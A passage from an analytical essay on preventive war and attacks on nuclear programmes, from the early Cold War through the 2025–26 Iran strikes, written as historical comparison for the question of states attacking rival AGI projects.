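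Ukraine has shown that such calculations can extend to nuclear forces. In June 2025, its Operation Spider's Web used smuggled drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers. Russia had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, as Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out, but it did not use nuclear weapons. Ukraine, however, was already fighting for its survival and had less to lose than a country at peace. A government thinking of attacking an American or Chinese data centre would have to consider whether its rival would show the same restraint.

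The argument that nuclear weapons will prevent violence over AGI is thus weaker for limited attacks. But Mueller notes that an attack small enough to hide or deny may do little damage. An attacker might need many such attacks, and each would give the victim another chance to identify who was responsible.

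## The American debate over attacking the Soviet Union, 1945–1954

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. American officials knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them, and some Americans, a few of them in senior posts, wanted a war or an ultimatum before it succeeded. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both rejected the idea. This is the closest historical parallel to the situation that worries people about AGI, in which one state holds a decisive technology and sees a rival getting close to acquiring it.

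### A small stockpile and a wrong forecast

The American atomic monopoly was weaker than most people supposed. Truman had no formal briefing on the size of the stockpile until April 1947, and the low figure shocked him, according to *Striking First*, a RAND study of preventive and preemptive attack. In December 1946 the Air Force had only 30 bombers that could carry atomic bombs. Even from overseas bases, the bombers could have reached many Soviet targets only on one-way missions. Planners had little intelligence on those targets beyond prewar maps and information the Germans had collected during the war.

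The American figures below come from records that the US government later declassified. The Soviet figures are estimates by outside researchers.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | about 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | about 300 | about 5 |
| 1951 | about 440 | about 25 |
| 1952 | about 840 | about 50 |
| 1953 | about 1,170 | about 120 |
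| 1954 | about 1,700 | about 150 |

Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied widely. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it might take 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had supervised American wartime science, wrote in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable.

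The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. An American weather plane collected radioactive dust from the explosion over the North Pacific a few days later, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington as writing that Soviet technical capacity exceeded what "our most pessimistic experts" had believed. Bush and Conant's forecast, however, had been about right. A president who relied on the CIA and planned to attack in 1952, a year before the agency's most probable date for a Soviet bomb, would have been three years too late.

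### Calls for war

In a January 1946 memorandum, Groves wrote that a realistic America would not let any country it was not firmly allied with have atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. He was describing an attack on a weapons programme, which is closer to most AGI scenarios than the all-out war that others discussed.

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He expected the threat to work. But in a May 1948 letter he accepted that the Soviet army might overrun Western Europe, and wrote, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while." He later denied having supported preventive war, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview, when he was president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. He saw no inconsistency,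 because the threat no longer made sense now that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons.

John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, was blunter. A 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine recalled him saying in 1950 that if people proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask "why not today?" The remark reached print only after his death. His views did not keep Eisenhower from appointing him to the Atomic Energy Commission.

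In the summer of 1950, soon after the Korean War began, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told an audience in Boston that Americans should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. Matthews kept his post until 1951, when Truman sent him to Ireland as ambassador.

Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, had been lecturing officers privately on the case for an atomic attack. According to TIME's *ARMED FORCES* (September 1950), he told a local reporter that, given the order, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". He later said he had picked the number five out of the air. Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, suspended him. Anderson ended up commanding a unit in Texas that trained aircraft mechanics.

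Anderson denied that he advocated preventive war. He argued that the Soviet Union had already declared its intention to destroy the United States, so the two countries were at war. He had made a similar argument in an official report on the bombing of Japan, writing that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force meant to destroy America. Under that definition, almost any preventive attack would count as self-defence.

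Others shared Anderson's view, though how many is uncertain. The strategist Bernard Brodie later described preventive war as a live issue before 1950 among a very small but earnest minority of Americans. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, argues that the idea fitted the way air planners thought. They believed that no defence could stop enemy bombers, so the best protection was to destroy the bombers first.

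### The official record

In their first paper on the subject, in October 1945, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treated the atomic bomb as a weapon for winning a war by destroying industry and terrorising cities. By February 1947 they were worried about a Soviet surprise attack, and a memorandum on industrial mobilisation stressed how much the United States would gain by recognising early that war was close and entering it early.

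They went further that December. The Chiefs had set up a board under Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to evaluate the atomic tests at Bikini. It recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that its armed forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Chiefs agreed that the president should consider the change and bracketed the relevant paragraphs in the report they sent him. In a covering letter, Defense Secretary James Forrestal explained that the proposal would make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack. Gentile notes that retaliating before an attack is hard to distinguish from prevention. Truman did not adopt the proposal.

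The Chiefs' own studies cast doubt on what a first strike would achieve. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reported on a planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities. It expected 6 to 8 million casualties and a 30% to 40% cut in Soviet industrial capacity, but no surrender. It thought the bombing would confirm to most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers, and would not seriously slow the Soviet army's advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and Asia. A second study, which Truman heard in January 1950, estimated that 70% to 85% of the bombers would reach their targets and that only half to two thirds of the industry near each target would be destroyed. Multiplied together, those figures suggest that the offensive would have destroyed about 35% to 57% of the industry it targeted.

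In April 1950 a group led by Paul Nitze of the State Department produced *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy prompted by the Soviet bomb. It warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack. It then compared four courses of action: existing policy, isolation, war and a rapid military build-up. Nitze's group called it a "powerful" argument for war that free countries might be unable to mobilise fully without such a crisis. But they rejected war because they thought that bombing alone would not make Moscow surrender and that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. They also thought that launching a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home, and that many people abroad would doubt that the war was just.

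They ruled out preventive war but accepted preemption, arguing that the United States should be ready to strike if a Soviet attack was under way or imminent.

Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, reads the document as a plan to build such military superiority that the United States could force Soviet power back without fighting, though historians often treat it as a plan for containment. He argues that the government never carried it out. The rearmament that began in late 1950 took two years to change the balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. Nitze complained in January 1953 that the United States was becoming "a sort of hedge-hog", unpleasant to attack but no great worry to anyone.

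Eisenhower came closer to considering preventive war than his public statements suggested. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, he wrote the letter that Powell cites on the indefinite cost of deterrence. In it he also wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs proposed provoking a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, denounced the idea as contrary to every principle on which the nation was founded.

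Meanwhile, officers at the Air War College were working on Project Control, a plan to use air power to coerce the Soviet Union. The United States would first fly reconnaissance missions over Soviet territory and demand political concessions, then attack if Moscow refused. Robert Bowie, Nitze's successor at the State Department, objected that the plan amounted to preventive war.

At a National Security Council meeting in June 1954, Eisenhower asked whether the United States should now get ready to fight the Soviet Union, and added that he had raised the question before, never facetiously. In August he told reporters that he would not even listen seriously to anybody who proposed preventive war. According to Trachtenberg, the government had settled on a defensive strategy by the end of the year. On 6 January 1955 Eisenhower approved a policy paper that ruled out preventive war, or any attempt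 to provoke a war, by the United States or its allies.

Eisenhower remained willing to preempt. In 1956 he told the Joint Chiefs that in a general war he would launch the bombers as soon as he learned that Russian troops were moving, and ask Congress for a declaration of war at the same time. He reasoned that the planes could be recalled, but that if they stayed on the ground they might never take off.

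### Why the United States held back

The simplest explanation for why the United States did not attack is that it had too few bombs, which fits the 1940s well. But most opponents of preventive war did not know how small the stockpile was, because it was secret, while the Air Force generals who argued most loudly for war were among the few who did. *Striking First* concludes that even under Eisenhower, when leaders had better information, most of the opposition was for other reasons.

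By 1953 the United States had about a thousand bombs, but the Soviet Union had over a hundred. A study that the Joint Chiefs received in February 1955 estimated that an American offensive would kill 60 million people and almost wipe out the Soviet bloc's industry. But planners could not be confident that it would destroy the Soviet atomic force, because they didn't know where all the airfields were. The United States therefore never had enough bombs without also facing a risk of nuclear retaliation.

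Fear for Western Europe better explains American restraint over the whole period. The Harmon committee, Nitze's group and the 1955 study all predicted that Soviet armies would advance after an American attack, and the 1955 study estimated that the allies could hold Central Europe for only a month or two with the weapons they then had. European governments understood that their countries would suffer from an American preventive war. In terms of the bargaining models, war would have destroyed a large share of what the two sides were competing for. Victory looked unattractive too. Eisenhower once remarked that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one, and he said that occupying the defeated countries would be far beyond American resources.

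Among the reasons the United States did not attack, *Striking First* gives most weight to morality and to the belief that a surprise attack would betray American traditions. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." He wrote that for posterity, but the moral objection also appears in secret papers, including NSC 68, and in Eisenhower's diary. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 75% of Americans rejected going to war while the United States still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs, and fewer than 14% supported it. The moral objection applied only to starting a war when the other side was not about to start one. Both administrations planned to bomb Soviet cities in any major war and were ready to strike first if warned of an imminent Soviet attack.

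Belief in containment probably mattered less in the American decision not to attack the Soviet Union than it seems to now that we know the Cold War ended peacefully. NSC 68 warned that existing policy was failing, and in 1953 Eisenhower doubted that the country could afford deterrence indefinitely. Truman and Eisenhower both chose deterrence partly because large conventional forces would have cost more.

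Scholars still disagree about how seriously American leaders took preventive war. In "A 'Wasting Asset'" (winter 1988–89), Trachtenberg argued that fear of losing the nuclear advantage ran through American strategy from 1949 to 1954 and influenced how much risk leaders would accept. They were cautious while the United States was rearming and bolder once it had rearmed. On this view, the preventive motive can shape policy without producing a preventive war. The political scientist Scott Silverstone puts more emphasis on a norm against preventive war in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007). *Striking First*, which relies heavily on Trachtenberg's evidence, concludes that Eisenhower almost certainly never came close to choosing war.

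The records alone can't show whether moral objections or expected losses kept the United States from attacking, because both were reasons not to. A better test would be a case in which leaders expected an attack to bring few losses.

### China's programme, 1963–64 and 1969

The American debate over China in the early 1960s comes closer to that. China had no nuclear weapons, it had quarrelled with the Soviet Union, and a raid on a few installations would not have required a general war. President Kennedy thought Mao Zedong was willing to sacrifice hundreds of millions of his own people, and hoped to restrain him with Soviet help. In July 1963 he asked his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev said that China was years from a bomb and showed little concern.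 There is no record that Harriman proposed a strike.

In December the Joint Chiefs reported that a conventional attack was feasible, but suggested considering nuclear weapons. In April 1964 Robert Johnson of the State Department's planning staff argued that a Chinese bomb would not be dangerous enough to justify the political cost of an attack. He added that the United States could not be sure it had found every production site, so even a successful raid might not stop China for more than a few years. Henry Rowen of the Defense Department disagreed and wanted a limited non-nuclear raid on two key installations, which he hoped would delay the programme by two to five years. He thought the short-term threat was small but the long-term one "horrendous", because China might have an intercontinental missile within 15 years and India might build its own bomb in response.

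In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against attacking China's nuclear sites alone but agreed to sound out the Soviet Union about joint action. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the idea over lunch with the Soviet ambassador, who seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October, and talk of a strike stopped.

Rowen's forecasts were good. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and China tested an intercontinental missile in 1980. But neither event brought the disaster he feared, and President Nixon had already visited Beijing in 1972. The case also weakens the moral explanation somewhat. Some officials worried about the precedent a strike would set, such as for an Egyptian attack on Israel's nuclear facilities, but the main arguments concerned political damage, missing intelligence and the short delay a raid would cause.

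Five years later the Soviet Union considered the same target. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if his country attacked China's nuclear facilities. The Americans made clear that they would disapprove. A Soviet defector, Arkady Shevchenko, later claimed that the defence minister, Marshal Grechko, had favoured a massive nuclear attack and that other officers had opposed him. The threat may have been a bluff. China agreed to border talks that autumn, so the threat was useful even though Moscow never carried it out.

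### How far the comparison holds for AGI

Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not go to war to keep it. This counts only weakly against their view, because the early American bomber force was poorly suited to such a war and AGI might give its owner a better weapon. The outcome may also have depended partly on who the two presidents were. The case is also a small sample, since it covers one government making the same decision repeatedly over nine years.

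The mistakes made in this debate seem likely to recur as AGI approaches. Intelligence services misjudged when the Soviet Union would have the bomb even though they understood the physics thoroughly, and nobody understands the path to AGI that well. Advocates of war compared the casualties of fighting immediately with those of fighting later, but paid little attention to what would happen to allies or to the defeated country. Eisenhower publicly rejected preventive war but privately had doubts about ruling it out, so reassuring statements from Washington or Beijing about attacks on AI projects would be weak evidence of what leaders were considering. Anderson's argument that building a weapon is already an act of war could easily be adapted to building a data centre.

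The debate over attacking China ended once China tested a bomb at Lop Nor, because everybody could see that it was too late. Without an equivalent test for AGI, leaders could go on considering an attack on a project for years, or rush into one because they think it will soon be too late.

Governments also owned the bomb programmes outright, yet Truman went 20 months without a formal account of his own stockpile. With AI, a president would depend on private companies to learn how capable American systems were, and a foreign government would depend partly on what those companies chose to announce. An attack would also hit firms whose customers and foreign investors might include some of the attacker's own citizens.

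Until 1949 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, but its threat to Western Europe still helped deter the United States from attacking. China and the United States can now destroy each other's cities, which should make both more cautious than Truman had to be. But Truman could expect to keep his own bombs whatever Stalin built, so he could wait and rely on deterrence. A government that expected a rival's AGI to disarm it would not think it could safely wait.

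## Sabotage, assassination and air strikes against nuclear programmes

The United States decided against attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes, but other governments have attacked such programmes, and since 1991 the United States has too. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, counts more than a dozen such attacks on countries without nuclear weapons since 1941. Attackers have used commandos, bombers, car bombs and a computer worm. These cases are better evidence about preventive attack than most, because leaders actually ordered the attacks and the victims had to decide how to respond.

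### Heavy water in Norway

German physicists chose heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, for the reactors they hoped to build during the Second World War. Their only source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. British commandos tried to reach it in November 1942, but their gliders crashed and the Germans executed the survivors. In February 1943 Norwegian saboteurs got inside and blew up the equipment without losing anyone. The Germans repaired it within months. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the site that November, which Fuhrmann says set production back by a few months. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water home in early 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegian civilians.

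These attacks deprived Germany of heavy water. But the German army had already concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and had handed the research to civilians. The Allies did not learn until late 1944 how little progress the Germans had made.

### Osirak, 1981

Israel tried to stop Iraq's reactor by other means before bombing it. France had agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, usually called Osirak. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores at a French factory in April 1979 and may have murdered three engineers working for the Iraqi programme. Iranian jets bombed the reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes, before it had begun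 operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not strike back.

Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The Israelis estimated 8 kg a year, the French 4 kg, the Iraqis 2 kg and the CIA 1 kg. Even an advanced bomb needs about 5 kg, so Iraq would have needed under eight months to make enough by the Israeli estimate and five years by the CIA's. The CIA also calculated that Iraq could reach 10 kg a year by surrounding the reactor core with uranium, but thought Iraq could hardly do this without the French or the international inspectors noticing. The main disagreement was therefore about whether Iraq could cheat undetected.

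Reiter thinks Iraq could not have used the Osirak reactor to make a bomb. To make enough plutonium for one, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in front of French technicians and probably cameras. France could then have cut off the fuel. But Iraq had agreed to admit the technicians only until 1989, so it might have waited for them to leave.

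The raid also led Saddam Hussein to release his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and tell him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could still confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraqi engineers worked elsewhere. The KGB taught the engineers how to disperse and disguise their buildings. They also switched from plutonium to uranium, which they planned to enrich in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994, but the Gulf War stopped the programme.

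Defenders of the raid reply that it achieved what Israel wanted, since Iraq had no bomb in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose case Reiter calls the best argued, says that the raid forced Iraq onto a route to the bomb that proved too difficult. Reiter answers that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid, because it had still not solved the problems of designing one.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources and finds that Israel's raid on the reactor set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also left Iraq with a slower technical route to a bomb. In Reiter's account, by contrast, Saddam had already ordered a bomb in 1979. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel helped to create the programme it feared. The war with Iran complicates both accounts, since it might have driven Saddam to seek a bomb even without the raid.

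### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the mission would have been easy, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback".

Israel then attacked alone and did not officially admit the raid until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, bulldozed the remains and did not retaliate. Few foreign leaders complained. Israel's silence probably helped to prevent a war, since President Assad never had to explain to his public why he was not responding. It would be much harder to keep quiet about the bombing of a large American or Chinese data centre.

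The attack on Syria's reactor came as close to permanent success as any of these attacks has. Syria had only one reactor and relied on a foreign supplier, and within four years it was in a civil war.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not acknowledged it. Its makers designed it to quietly take control of industrial equipment and break the plant's fragile centrifuges (Van Dine, 2016). Natanz was not connected to the internet, so somebody had to carry the worm in, probably on a USB drive or a contractor's laptop.

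*To kill a centrifuge*, by the engineer Ralph Langner, describes two ways the Stuxnet worm attacked Iranian centrifuges. An early version closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges, while it played recordings of normal readings to the operators. A later version changed the speed of the rotors by altering the devices that control the motors, as Infosecurity Magazine explained in *Stuxnet likely took out 1000 Iranian nuclear fuel centrifuges*. Iranian engineers saw machines breaking for no obvious reason, but these centrifuges often broke anyway, which made the sabotage harder to recognise.

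Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed at Natanz in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Within about three months it had taken roughly 1,000 of them out of service. Albright, Brannan and Walrond judged that the Stuxnet worm could have been the cause, since the losses were higher than normal wear would explain (*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, 2010).

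Stuxnet broke about 11.5% of Iran's centrifuges. If all the centrifuges had been enriching uranium at the same rate, and Iran had taken a year to replace the broken ones, it would have lost about six weeks' production. The true figure could be higher or lower, because many of the installed centrifuges were not yet in use. The delay would have reached a year or more only if Stuxnet had also made the Iranians afraid to expand.

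The New York Times reported in 2012 that people in the Obama administration thought the sabotage had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. Outside researchers were more sceptical. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence circumstantial and suggested that the 2009 version might even have helped Tehran on balance. The Cato Institute pointed out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. This shows that Stuxnet did not stop the programme, but not how much faster the stock would have grown without it. The officials had a reason to make a secret operation sound worthwhile, while the sceptics had to work from published inspection reports.

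Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, argues that an attack as complicated as Stuxnet needs resources that strong states are more likely to have, and adds only a little to their power. Some strategists had instead seen Stuxnet as proof that cyberattacks would let weak states threaten strong ones. Lindsay also thinks that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, because the attacker wants to do some harm without starting a war.

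This is consistent with Mueller's view that nuclear weapons would not deter every small or hidden attack on an AI project, and that such attacks might do little damage. But Lindsay was writing in 2013, and AI agents that find security flaws by themselves could make such attacks cheaper. These agents could also help defenders find the flaws first.

Iran may have retaliated in kind, but neither side went to war over the cyberattacks. American officials blamed Iran for attacks on the websites of American banks between 2011 and 2013, and for a virus that wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012.

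### Killing scientists

In December 1944 the American intelligence service sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player who spoke German, to hear the physicist Werner Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to shoot Heisenberg if he seemed close to building a bomb. Berg correctly concluded that Heisenberg was not close, but the lecture was weak evidence for deciding whether to kill him.

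The best-known campaign took place in Iran. Between January 2010 and January 2012 attackers killed four people connected with the nuclear programme, mostly with bombs attached to cars or hidden beside the road. In November 2020 Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence services regarded as the head of Iran's earlier weapons work, died in an ambush that reportedly involved a remote-controlled machine gun. Iran blamed Israel for all five deaths. Israel did not claim them at the time, but most outside experts believe it was responsible.

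Researchers have studied these killings far less than air strikes, and their effects are difficult to measure. William Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, reviewed the history in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2012 and doubted that the benefits justified the risks. Killing one person matters most in a small programme where a few people hold most of the knowledge. Iran had trained thousands of nuclear scientists and engineers by 2010, and its stock of uranium kept growing throughout the campaign. The killings may have frightened some people out of joining the programme, but nobody outside Iran knows how many.

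The political effects are easier to see. A month after the killing in January 2012, somebody stuck a magnetic bomb to an Israeli diplomat's car in Delhi and wounded his wife. Israel blamed Iran. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that required more enrichment and less cooperation with inspectors. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, closer than ever to the roughly 90% that bomb makers want. Iran was also responding to the United States' abandonment of the 2015 nuclear agreement three years earlier, and it wanted bargaining power in the talks about restoring it. Four years later, the 60% uranium had become the main reason for alarm.

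AI research might be more vulnerable to assassination than a mature nuclear programme if a few hundred people hold its most important insights, since most of them live without bodyguards. It would become less vulnerable as AI systems took over the research.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day campaign that combined most of these methods. Its aircraft bombed nuclear sites and its forces killed military commanders and at least 14 nuclear scientists, by Israel's count. One of the dead, Fereydoon Abbasi, had survived a car bomb in 2010 and later run Iran's atomic energy organisation. The United States bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and later fired some at an American base in Qatar, causing no casualties there. By official counts the fighting killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in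 Israel.

American officials said that the strikes had set Iran back by about two years. A leaked assessment from the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, put the delay at a few months. The estimates may differ partly because they were of different things, since rebuilding the enrichment plants would take much longer than making a crude bomb from uranium that Iran had already enriched.

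The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the attack. By the agency's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors left Iran for their safety at the end of June 2025, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed on an inspection procedure in September, but Iran cancelled it in November.

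The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a much larger war. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and fired missiles and drones at Israel and several Arab states, hitting commercial data centres among other targets. The war damaged nuclear facilities again. The United States and Iran later agreed on a ceasefire, but American aircraft struck Iran in May despite the agreement.

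The latest assessment of the programme dates from November 2026. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that the agency had been monitoring. But Iran has another plant at Isfahan, which no inspector has seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a network of tunnels where Iran stores uranium enriched to 60%. Satellites have photographed vehicles moving nearby.

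The agency has had no access to any of Iran's declared sites except the Bushehr power plant, which inspectors visited in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That month, its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in June that most people thought the stockpile was still near the Isfahan plant, as The Times of Israel reported in *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency cannot rule out that Iran has moved some of it to a weapons programme, but has not found that it did. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding that Iran let the inspectors back in, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand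 inspections* (2026).

The attacks therefore removed much of Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also left outsiders knowing far less about the uranium it had. A government that bombed a rival's data centres would face a similar problem if the rival moved its trained models and chips elsewhere, and a model is much easier to hide than 440 kg of uranium.

### When states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) gathered every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that attacks were more likely when the two states had already fought each other, when the target was highly autocratic and when the two states' foreign policies conflicted. Another team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and got the same result for past conflict. This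 confirms the calculation, but the result still depends on a small number of attacks and on how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified them.

In January 2012, when newspapers were full of talk about an Israeli raid on Iran, Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that an attack was less likely than the coverage implied, partly because the two countries had never fought a direct war. Israel did not attack the nuclear programme until June 2025, the year after the two countries first openly bombarded each other's territory. This fits their theory that past fighting makes such attacks more likely, but by then Iran also had weaker air defences and a much larger uranium stockpile, and either could explain the timing. On this measure, an attack between the United States and China is unlikely, because their troops last fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s.

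Fuhrmann and Kreps also found little sign that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation deterred attackers, but individual decisions suggest otherwise. Although Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, India called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared condemnation abroad. Bush gave a similar reason for not bombing Syria. When American officials considered attacking North Korea's reactor in 1994, General Gary Luck warned that the North Koreans would "be coming south". The statistical result may still be right on average. But a government that thought the consequences of an attack would obviously be too severe may never have planned one, so its restraint would not appear in the data.

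Having a civilian purpose has done little to protect nuclear sites from attack. Osirak was a research reactor under international inspection, and the Bushehr power station, which Iraq bombed repeatedly in the 1980s, was meant to produce electricity. Owners of AI data centres can't assume that attackers would spare a site because it also runs hospital software.

### Whether attacks work

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. It found that the peacetime raids delayed the target's programme modestly. Wartime attacks delayed programmes less, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American aircraft did not bomb some Iraqi facilities because nobody had told the planners about them.

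They also found that the attacks that caused real delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, when attacks are hardest to justify under international law. An attack on an AGI project would be similarly hard to justify, because data centres have so many civilian uses.

In her Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that is partway there may give up or try harder. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, has powerful people who stand to gain from it, and may want a bomb to deter another attack. She expected an attack on Iran to have this last effect. As of November 2026 there is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb, but the lack of inspections makes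 it difficult to know what it is doing.

Even a successful attack usually only delays a programme, so its value depends on what happens during the delay. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak looks better in hindsight because a war and strict inspections ended Iraq's programme ten years later, which nobody could have planned at the time. Stuxnet's defenders can argue that it gave negotiators time to reach the 2015 agreement. Similarly, a state that delayed a rival's AGI project by a few months would need to catch up, reach an agreement or attack again before the delay ended.

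### What is missing from the record

An unknown amount of sabotage is missing from the historical record. Researchers found Stuxnet because it spread to computers outside Natanz. If it had stayed there, Iran might have gone on blaming bad parts, and historians would not know about the attack. Any sabotage that victims never noticed may have been the most effective, but failed operations also stay secret, so the missing cases could make sabotage look either more or less effective than it is.

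Threats that worked are missing too. A government may have given up a nuclear programme, or never started one, because it expected an attack. This would count as a success for preventive force, but there would be no attack to record and perhaps no document. Some governments also came close to attacking and then stopped. Besides India, Fuhrmann lists Egypt, which planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and the Soviet Union, which asked for American help in attacking a South African enrichment plant in the 1970s. He also quotes William Perry, the American defence secretary during the North Korean crisis, as saying that the United States had been "prepared to risk a war" over the programme. A diplomatic agreement ended that crisis. Counting only the attacks that went ahead makes attacking seem safer than it was, since leaders tended to abandon the plans that looked most likely to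 start a war.

Almost all the targets were also weaker than the attacker and had no nuclear weapons. The few exceptions include Libya, which wanted to raid Dimona after the Osirak attack but could not find a partner, and Iraq, which fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991 and missed. Most of the covert attacks stayed below the level of war, but the victims often had little ability to escalate. Iran was more able to than most, and when the United States and Israel attacked more than its nuclear programme in 2026, it closed one of the world's main oil routes. China or the United States could do far more damage in response to an attack on its AI programme.

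## What it would take to disable a rival's AI effort

Most attacks on nuclear programmes only delayed them. The delay from an attack on an AI programme would depend on how much the attacker must destroy and how fast the victim can replace it. Published analyses suggest that it is easy to disable a single data centre for months, but very hard to stop a whole national programme for more than a few years.

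### What the victim could copy and what it would have to rebuild

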